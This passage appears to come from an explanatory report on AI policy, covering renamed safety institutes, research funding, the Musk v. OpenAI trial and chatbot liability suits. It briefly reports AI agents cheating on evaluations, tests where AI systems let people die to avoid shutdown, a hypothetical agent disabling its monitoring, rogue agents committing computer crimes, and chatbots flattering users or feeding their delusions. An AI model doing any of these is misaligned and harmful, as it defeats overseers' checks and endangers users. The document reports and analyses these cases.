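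The center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn, after Trump's "super intelligence" order. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are nearly word for word those of June 2025. Its recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a study of how AI agents cheat on evaluations. Such cheating is an ordinary measurement problem, but it also matters for loss of control, because people cannot judge whether they can control a system that cheats on their tests.

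In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Later that month NIST published CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring uplift, so the center still explains its methods, but without the results outsiders cannot check whether its tests cover anything beyond weapons and cyberattacks.

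The British institute now describes its mission more broadly than Kyle did. The AI Security Institute aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing them. It has continued some of its work on society since the renaming. In December 2025 its researchers and their academic partners published an experiment on what makes chatbots persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with 19 models. That month the institute also reported that about a third of the British people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support in the past year.

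In July 2026 the prime minister broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing department. It does not mention the bias programs that Kyle had cited as the reason the institute could leave bias out of its work.

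### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The international summits that had encouraged governments to create the institutes became broader as the institutes' mandates narrowed. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union focused on the most capable models and agreed that developers and governments share responsibility for testing. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Commerce Department presented its institute's strategy and plans for a global network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

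France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration in favor of open, inclusive and ethical AI. It also covered AI's energy use and effects on work, the two harms missing from both institutes' tasks. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put policies for growth ahead of safety regulation. Britain complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" and had too little on national security. Three days after the summit ended, Kyle renamed the British institute.

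The two governments therefore had different objections. Vance objected to regulation in general, while Britain wanted more attention to one kind of risk.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with seven themes that included human capital, efficient use of resources, and safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The declaration is also voluntary, so the American signature is weak evidence that Washington had begun to treat jobs or electricity as AI risks.

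### Who pays for which research

Research money comes from the institutes, public research agencies and private foundations. The table lists the main announcements and the amounts funders offered or pledged, not the amounts researchers have received.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | National Science Foundation and Amazon | $20 million | Fairness in AI |
| 2023 | National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | $20 million | Safety of systems that learn |
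| June 2023 | UK Research and Innovation | £31 million | Responsible AI |
| October 2023 | British technology department | Up to £400,000 | Bias (Fairness Innovation Challenge) |
| November 2023 | Ten American foundations | More than $200 million | AI in the public interest |
| May 2024 | British institute | £8.5 million | Society's resilience to AI (Systemic Safety Grants) |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $40 million | Technical AI safety |
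| March 2025 | British institute | £5 million | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience (Challenge Fund) |
| July 2025 | British institute and partners | £15 million | Alignment, meaning how to make models act as people intend (Alignment Project) |
| October 2025 | Ten American foundations | $500 million over five years | Democracy, work, education, culture and security |

The British institute's grants changed noticeably. In October 2024 it opened applications for the Systemic Safety Grants, which offered up to £200,000 a project for research on problems such as deepfakes, misinformation and unexpected AI failures in banking. The Challenge Fund opened three weeks after the renaming and kept societal resilience as one of its four subjects. The Alignment Project, the largest of the three, pays for research on the models themselves and offers up to £1 million a project.

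Kyle's argument that others were handling bias is only partly convincing. The Fairness Innovation Challenge had at most £400,000, less than 3 percent of the Alignment Project's budget. The £31 million program from UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, is a better example, but Kyle did not mention it in the letter. According to Raconteur, the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 to invest in British companies such as Isomorphic Labs. Both amounts are small beside that fund, and the institute's two grant calls since the renaming total £20 million, or 4 percent of it.

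The National Science Foundation, the main American agency for basic research outside medicine, changed direction more sharply. In April 2025 it began canceling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and gave research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation as examples. NSF now justifies its AI spending as a way to secure American leadership and economic competitiveness, whereas it justified its earlier programs on fairness and safety by the harm the research might prevent.

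Private funders have been moving in both directions. Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI. It expected to spend its $40 million within about five months, or $8 million a month. The ten foundations that announced their plan, called Humanity AI, in October 2025 would spend about the same each month:

$500 million ÷ 60 months ≈ $8.3 million a month

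The similarity is partly a coincidence. The $40 million was one of several funding calls by a single funder, and the foundations' pledge also covers education and the arts. But the comparison shows that present social harms, including AI's effect on jobs, attract substantial private money. Work on these harms has fewer supporters in the British and American governments.

### Did the new words change the funding?

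In the United States, much of the money moved before Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute in January. In March NIST sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness", and in April the National Science Foundation began canceling grants. This sequence fits a change in government priorities that affected funding first and the institute's name later, rather than a new name that changed what the government funded.

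In early 2025, according to press reports, National Science Foundation staff searched existing grants for terms associated with diversity programs. Officials had chosen the terms to enforce a policy, but the terms themselves influenced which projects the policy affected. A project could attract attention because of its vocabulary, so researchers had a reason to describe the same work differently.

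The change of governing party in Britain does not explain the timing of the institute's new name. Labour took office in July 2024, Kyle's department opened the grants on deepfakes and misinformation three months later, and Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025. Most of the money offered since then has gone to alignment, which is mainly about models that do not do what people want, although the word "security" would suggest grants on crime and weapons. Kyle's remark about capabilities suggests that rapid progress in AI could explain both the name and the grants.

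A better test would compare two funders under the same government, only one of which changed its name. The institute and UK Research and Innovation both answered to Kyle's department in 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that research on discrimination fell from 30 to 10 percent of the institute's grants, and from 30 to 22 percent at UK Research and Innovation. The second drop would be an estimate of what happened across the government, and would leave this much for the changes at the institute:

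(30 − 10) − (30 − 22) = 12 percentage points

Even those 12 points could not be attributed to the name, because Kyle changed the institute's instructions on the same day. To separate the two effects, one would also need to read the applications. If researchers stopped proposing work on bias after the renaming, the name may have discouraged them. If they kept proposing it and the institute kept refusing, the instructions are the more likely cause.

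The switch to "super intelligence" comes closer to an experiment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order left the legal definition unchanged and exempted existing contracts and grants. CAISSI's tasks also stayed almost the same. Someone could therefore compare grants an agency awarded under the old term with new ones from the same program, run by the same officials. If the new grants went more often to projects on very advanced systems and less often to projects on hiring software, for example, the new term would be a plausible cause.

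That comparison may soon become less clear. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a legal definition for Congress and advise whether the new definition should replace the existing one. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most advanced systems, programs funded under it could no longer pay for research on simpler ones, even if their officials wanted to.

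## The exclusion of extinction risk from the Musk v. OpenAI trial

In spring 2026, a federal judge in Oakland, California, allowed an expert to tell the jury in Musk v. OpenAI that AI could discriminate, displace workers and help hackers, but not that it could wipe out humanity. The case was about a charity's money, and the judge applied ordinary rules on expert evidence. Those rules could produce a different result in a lawsuit about catastrophic risk.

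### Why a lawsuit about a charity involved AI risk

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk gave it $38 million in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust, meaning the use of a charity's assets for something other than its purpose, and for unjust enrichment. He also sued Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, for helping. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages, which Local News Matters put at up to $134 billion, paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

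AI risk came up in the trial because of OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk and Altman both said they had wanted OpenAI to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, safely and for everyone's benefit. If AGI is dangerous, a developer that drops its charitable duties for profit has done something much worse than change its legal form. Musk's lawyers therefore hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, to explain the technology and its risks. His fee was $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

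### The rules on expert evidence

Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) reports that the two sides made their requests to exclude evidence in late February. OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep all of Russell's testimony from the jury, citing two of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give the jury an opinion if the judge first finds it relevant and reliable. Reliability concerns the expert's method, so a judge can admit an opinion without agreeing with it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking, among other things, whether the method can be tested and how often it gives wrong answers. Rule 403, which applies to all kinds of evidence, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.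 For example, a judge might exclude a gruesome photograph that would anger jurors but prove little.

The rule against hearsay also limits expert testimony. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Experts may use other people's work to form an opinion, but they may not simply repeat other people's conclusions to the jury, because the opposing lawyers can't question the people who reached them.

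### Four opinions, three admitted

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on March 25 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of "misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction".
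3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
4. The risks could become catastrophic if people do not deal with them adequately.

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI argued that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined its own safety practices. She disagreed, because AI's power and risks bore directly on Musk's account of why the pursuit of profit broke OpenAI's commitments. She also saw no unfair prejudice, because Musk himself ran a for-profit AI company. Presumably she meant that a warning about the whole industry would not turn jurors against OpenAI alone.

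OpenAI also objected that the opinion on incentives rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the opinion because Russell had long experience and cited the enormous private investment in AI.

She excluded the opinion on catastrophe. Russell's report cited probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, and OpenAI called them hearsay that he had not analyzed. At a hearing on March 13, OpenAI's lawyer had put the figure at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, and argued that it would make jurors fear for their families. Over the whole decade, those rates give:

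1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Russell did not adopt the estimate that the lawyer attributed to him. Musk's lawyers said he had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk exists, not as his own opinion of the probabilities. Russell had taken the same position under oath in December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that when OpenAI's side asked whether any scientifically reliable method could produce such a percentage, he called it the right question and said he did not know where the widely quoted estimates came from. He described one estimate of 25 percent as its author's best guess.

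Gonzalez Rogers therefore treated the figures as other people's statements that Russell was repeating. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof.

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a different uncertain estimate. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had calculated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. He considered Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI and his nonfinancial contributions. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the facts were unusual enough to justify a new method, and that jurors could decide how much the choice of factors mattered. Wazzan's range is wide,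 but he had worked it out himself and could defend each step under questioning, which Russell could not do for the extinction figures.

### The argument on April 30

The trial began in late April. Before Russell testified, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical probabilities, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Nearly all her written reasons did concern the numbers, but she had excluded the whole opinion, which contains no number in Russell's summary. She then told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

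Molo, Musk's lawyer, insisted that the risk was real and said it was ironic that a company claiming to care about AI safety wanted to keep the jury from hearing about the danger. "I believe that you believe that," the judge replied, adding that his own client was developing the same technology. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her main reason: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The judge added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

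This reason goes further than the written order in March, which rested mainly on Russell's inability to vouch for the figures. The concern in April, that the subject would sidetrack a trial about a charity, would have kept out even a carefully derived estimate.

The jury had already heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI could cure every disease and make everyone wealthy but "could also kill everyone", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Musk was explaining why he founded OpenAI, and a witness can do that without showing that the fear was justified, whereas an expert who said the same thing would have been offering it as fact.

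Gonzalez Rogers also restricted evidence about present harms. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who reported live from the courtroom, wrote that she excluded the safety details of specific products. That protected Musk from a close examination of Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Grok had posted racist messages and generated sexual images of children. She allowed some questions about xAI because Musk had contrasted nonprofit with for-profit motives. A party that raises a subject may lose its protection against evidence on it, which lawyers call opening the door.

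### What Russell told the jury

Russell had 30 minutes for his main testimony on May 4. AIChief's *Individual vs. systemic risk*, a copy of a live report by The Verge, describes most of it as a general overview of AI risks. He began with harm to individuals, such as discrimination by algorithms and chatbots that reinforce delusions. He then turned to job loss, said that computer science students were already struggling to find work, and predicted that the trend would speed up. OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and the judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on. When the lawyer asked about jobs again, she sustained another objection.

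Russell also testified about people using AI for cyberattacks. When he mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model, OpenAI's lawyer had the remark struck from the record as outside the scope of his testimony. The jury therefore heard about misuse in general and a little about job loss. It also heard that AI systems might be misaligned, but not how severe the consequences of losing control of them could be. None of his four opinions named electricity use, and press accounts of his testimony do not mention it.

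Russell spent the rest of his testimony on the race to AGI. He told the court that the first company to reach AGI would have a very large and growing advantage, and that there was a tension between pursuing AGI and safety. Under cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he had not evaluated the company's structure or its safety policies, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, which reproduces a TechCrunch article. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that Musk still had to connect this general pressure to a particular decision by OpenAI that broke a commitment. Testimony about extinction would not have made that connection either.

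### A verdict about dates

On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports, citing the verdict form, that they answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim, and did not rule on his accusations. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

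OpenAI argued that the harm Musk complained of had occurred before the cut-off dates, which The American Bazaar reported as August 5, 2021, for one claim, August 5, 2022, for another, and November 14, 2021, for the claim against Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyer showed the jury a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Musk said that Altman had later reassured him.

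Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), he complained that the judge and jury had decided the case on a "calendar technicality". An appeal on the deadlines would not reopen the question of extinction. His lawyers could challenge the exclusion separately, but appeals courts give trial judges broad discretion over evidence and generally overlook errors that did not affect the result. Testimony from Russell about extinction would not have changed the date when Musk learned of OpenAI's plans.

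### What the ruling decided

Gonzalez Rogers's ruling covered only what one jury could hear. It does not bind other judges, and she made no finding that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. "There are risks, sure," she said on April 30. Her written reasons were about borrowed figures and unfair prejudice, and she heard no evidence on whether extinction was likely, though NTD also quotes her as saying that Russell could testify to the risks she had "found credible", which may sound like a verdict on the others.

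The judge also did not endorse the risks she allowed into evidence. Jurors may believe or reject an admitted opinion, but this jury did neither because it decided the case on the deadlines. It would be equally wrong to cite the trial as proof that AI displaces workers or that extinction risk is imaginary.

### OpenAI's own warnings

OpenAI's motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and described his views as "dystopian" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a civil society group, accused the company of a double standard, as The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports. Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. In 2015 Altman had said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. OpenAI's charter also warns of a late-stage race to AGI without enough time for safety precautions, yet its lawyers argued that concerns about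 such a race were irrelevant to the case. (The Midas Project is not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had sent it a sweeping subpoena during the same lawsuit.)

OpenAI's legal position is easier to defend than its language. Someone can sign a one-sentence statement that extinction risk deserves the world's attention and still think that no witness should give a jury an annual percentage without being able to explain it. At trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's motives and did not attack his concerns about AGI, according to Axios. But by using words like "doomer" and "dystopian", OpenAI disparaged the belief itself, which its chief executive had publicly endorsed.

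Altman's signature might have been better evidence for Musk than Russell's figures. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it. The signature could have helped show what Altman thought was at stake, though not that he was right. It would still have had to be relevant to the charity claims and pass Rule 403, and after April 30 the judge would almost certainly have excluded it.

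### What expert evidence on catastrophe could pass

In a case where catastrophe was the issue, the judge's April objection would disappear. Suppose that a state sued a developer for ignoring a risk that its model would help someone make a nerve agent. The court would have to hear about mass casualties, because the lawsuit would make no sense without them. Testimony about the danger would also be worth more as proof, so it would take a greater danger of prejudice to exclude it. (A state court would apply its own rules, but California's also require an expert to have a sound basis.)

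Reliability would still be a problem. The easiest testimony to admit would be about experiments that the expert has run or studied closely. Russell said in his deposition that there was qualitative evidence of AI systems letting people die to avoid being switched off. Without estimating the probability of extinction, he could describe how researchers set up such tests, how often the behavior occurred and why a test may differ from real use.

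A number could get in if the expert could defend each step, as Wazzan could. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI agent tries to disable its monitoring in 12 of 400 test runs, and that the monitor misses 5 percent of these attempts. A company that runs the agent 10,000 times a year could then expect:

10,000 × 12/400 × 5% = 15 undetected attempts a year

Lawyers could argue that the agent behaves differently outside tests, and a judge might well leave that argument to the jury. But nobody has comparable data for the steps from an undetected attempt to a system that people cannot shut down, and from there to mass death. An expert who guessed at those steps would produce a number no better founded than the ones Gonzalez Rogers excluded.

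Surveys are another way to present expert opinion to a jury. The researchers who asked 272 experts to rate AI risks could explain how they chose the experts and worded the questions, so their testimony would be more than hearsay. Such a survey is sound evidence of what experts believe, but much weaker evidence of how likely the harm is, because the experts may all be guessing. A judge could fear that jurors would miss the difference.

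In his deposition, Russell makes an argument that needs only a rough estimate of extinction risk. He thinks people would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and sees no reason to believe that the actual risk is close to that low. A risk of 1 percent a year would be a million times his limit. If that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times his limit. The argument's weakness is that nobody can tell how wrong an estimate is without knowing how its author reached it, and an estimate a million times too high would erase the gap.

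In an ordinary lawsuit, that uncertainty hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove the claim. Legislators could reverse the burden by requiring developers to show that the risk is below a set limit. Developers would then need a reliable way to estimate it.

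## Who can be made to pay for AI harm

Most of the lawsuits that accuse AI developers of causing harm concern people who died or had a mental health crisis. These suits follow ordinary injury law, under which a bereaved family has a stronger case than a worker who lost a job to a chatbot, because the family has suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate and can name a company that may have caused it. Insurers define AI risk differently. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies, whatever the harm.

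### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant needs an injury that the law recognizes. Death, bodily injury and damaged property qualify. Lost money usually qualifies only if it follows from one of these, and lawyers call a loss that doesn't a "pure economic loss". Suppose a defective warehouse robot breaks the wrist of a worker who earns $45,000 a year and can't work for three months. Besides medical costs, the robot's manufacturer owes lost wages of:

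$45,000 × 3/12 = $11,250

If a chatbot that works as designed replaces the same worker, who is then unemployed for a year, the worker loses four times as much in wages, but the developer owes nothing.

The plaintiff must also show that the defendant was careless or sold something defective. Negligence requires that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so. Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer can be liable if the product was defective. Plaintiffs therefore want courts to treat a chatbot as a product, while developers prefer to call it a service or a form of speech.

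Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. The claimant generally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or the product's defect. This is close to the test of marginal risk, because a chatbot did not cause an attack if the attacker would have done the same with a search engine. The harm must also have been foreseeable, though it need not have been likely. A developer that has publicly warned that its systems might escape control would struggle to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

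Courts award compensation only after someone has suffered harm, so nobody can claim damages for the risk of extinction. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and several states are now asking for such orders.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

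On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). At this early stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's account is true and decide whether the claims could succeed in law. The order does not find that the app caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway reviewed earlier cases and found that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, so parents who blamed a violent video game for a killing had lost. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Conway drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within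 it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, the lack of any way to report problems, and chatbots that imitated human habits such as stuttering.

The distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its human mannerisms consist largely of the words it produces. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. On that reasoning, a plaintiff could attribute almost any harmful answer to a defect in the design that allowed it.

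Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty. Custody is the usual reason for holding one person responsible for another's suicide, and the company did not have custody of Sewell. But under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk, and Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the danger when they released the app. For the failure-to-warn claim, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the danger. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

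The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment protects what the chatbot produces. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why the words a language model strings together express anything.

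Google remained in the case too. Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI, and that its own staff had studied the dangers of such models. The order cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, among other writings, on this point. Liability for helping someone else commit a wrong requires actual knowledge of the wrong, so research that a company's employees publish about the dangers of its models can become evidence against the company.

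Garcia and the defendants settled in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling. Critics thought the ruling too generous. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Eric Goldman, a law professor, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision might give plaintiffs false hope and would encourage more suits, and more did follow. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, adds that this approach is costly for developers even when they win, because plaintiffs can demand internal tests and risk assessments long before a trial.

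### Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, and wrongful death. The strict liability claim relies on what an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website. The parents say that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would address whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race.

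OpenAI denies liability, arguing that Adam misused ChatGPT, broke its terms of service and ignored repeated suggestions to seek help, as Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Misuse here means any use the supplier did not intend. The misuse defense is limited because manufacturers generally have to anticipate foreseeable misuse, and a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is easy to foresee. The claim that Adam ignored suggestions to seek help is more useful to OpenAI, since it supports an argument that the product did warn him or did not cause his death.

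Other families and former users have brought similar claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined twelve of them for joint handling in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. The judge also suspended the cases, including any new challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over. The order therefore did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers who asked for coordination blame design features including a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, a tendency to flatter, and constant availability.

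The claims become harder when the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself, and both estates are suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and, Courthouse News reports, accused OpenAI of misstating the law. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions that led to the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged her son's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling concerned which court may hear the case, so OpenAI can still contest every element of the claim.

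A woman suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. The outcome could therefore depend on what OpenAI's systems flagged in the gunman's conversations.

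### Suits by state attorneys general

States can sue under consumer protection laws, which forbid deceptive claims, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state can generally enforce these laws by showing that a company's statements about safety were misleading, so the more a developer advertises its product as safe, the stronger the state's case becomes. A private claimant under Florida's law also has to prove causation and actual damages.

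Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, weakened users' critical thinking and got children addicted. The complaint contrasts these harms with advertising that presented ChatGPT as fit to run a 2,000-acre farm and suitable for teenagers. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as health or safety. A nuisance claim lets a state ask a court to end a danger, whether or not ChatGPT is a product.

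On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the harms the suits allege. Most are physical or could become physical, such as suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. The states also mention bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. All the alleged harms concern what ChatGPT does to its users or helps them do.

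The eight states also complain about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. They cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states want a court to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept loss of control out of the Musk trial because that case was not about AI safety. The subject may be unavoidable in the states' cases, but they will need evidence about OpenAI's systems that a judge considers reliable. A ban on a line of research is also a much bigger request than an order to stop advertising a chatbot as safe, and judges usually match the remedy to the violation.

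OpenAI says it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. None of the nine states had won or lost on the merits when the October suits were filed. Kentucky had already sued over a chatbot, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes its complaint as a template for other states.

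### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, including AI systems, which settles the question that Conway could only answer in part. EU countries must apply the directive to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Open-source software that is not supplied commercially is exempt.

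The directive gives people a claim for these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used exclusively for professional purposes
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A claimant can also recover financial losses that result from such damage. Someone who develops diagnosed depression because of a chatbot could claim lost wages, but someone who loses their job to the chatbot could not. The preamble lists pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination as harms that do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so the 400 women rejected by the biased hiring tool described earlier would have to rely on discrimination law. Companies cannot claim because only natural persons have that right.

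The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. Because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027, this presumption will help few victims of those systems in the first year. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely.

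A manufacturer can still be liable when a third party misuses its product. If a hacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. But the manufacturer may not be liable if a thief gets past a chatbot's safeguards and steals money from an account, because the stolen money may count as a pure economic loss.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault under national law, which can cover harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People bringing these claims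 still depend on national rules, which differ between countries.

### Four claimants compared

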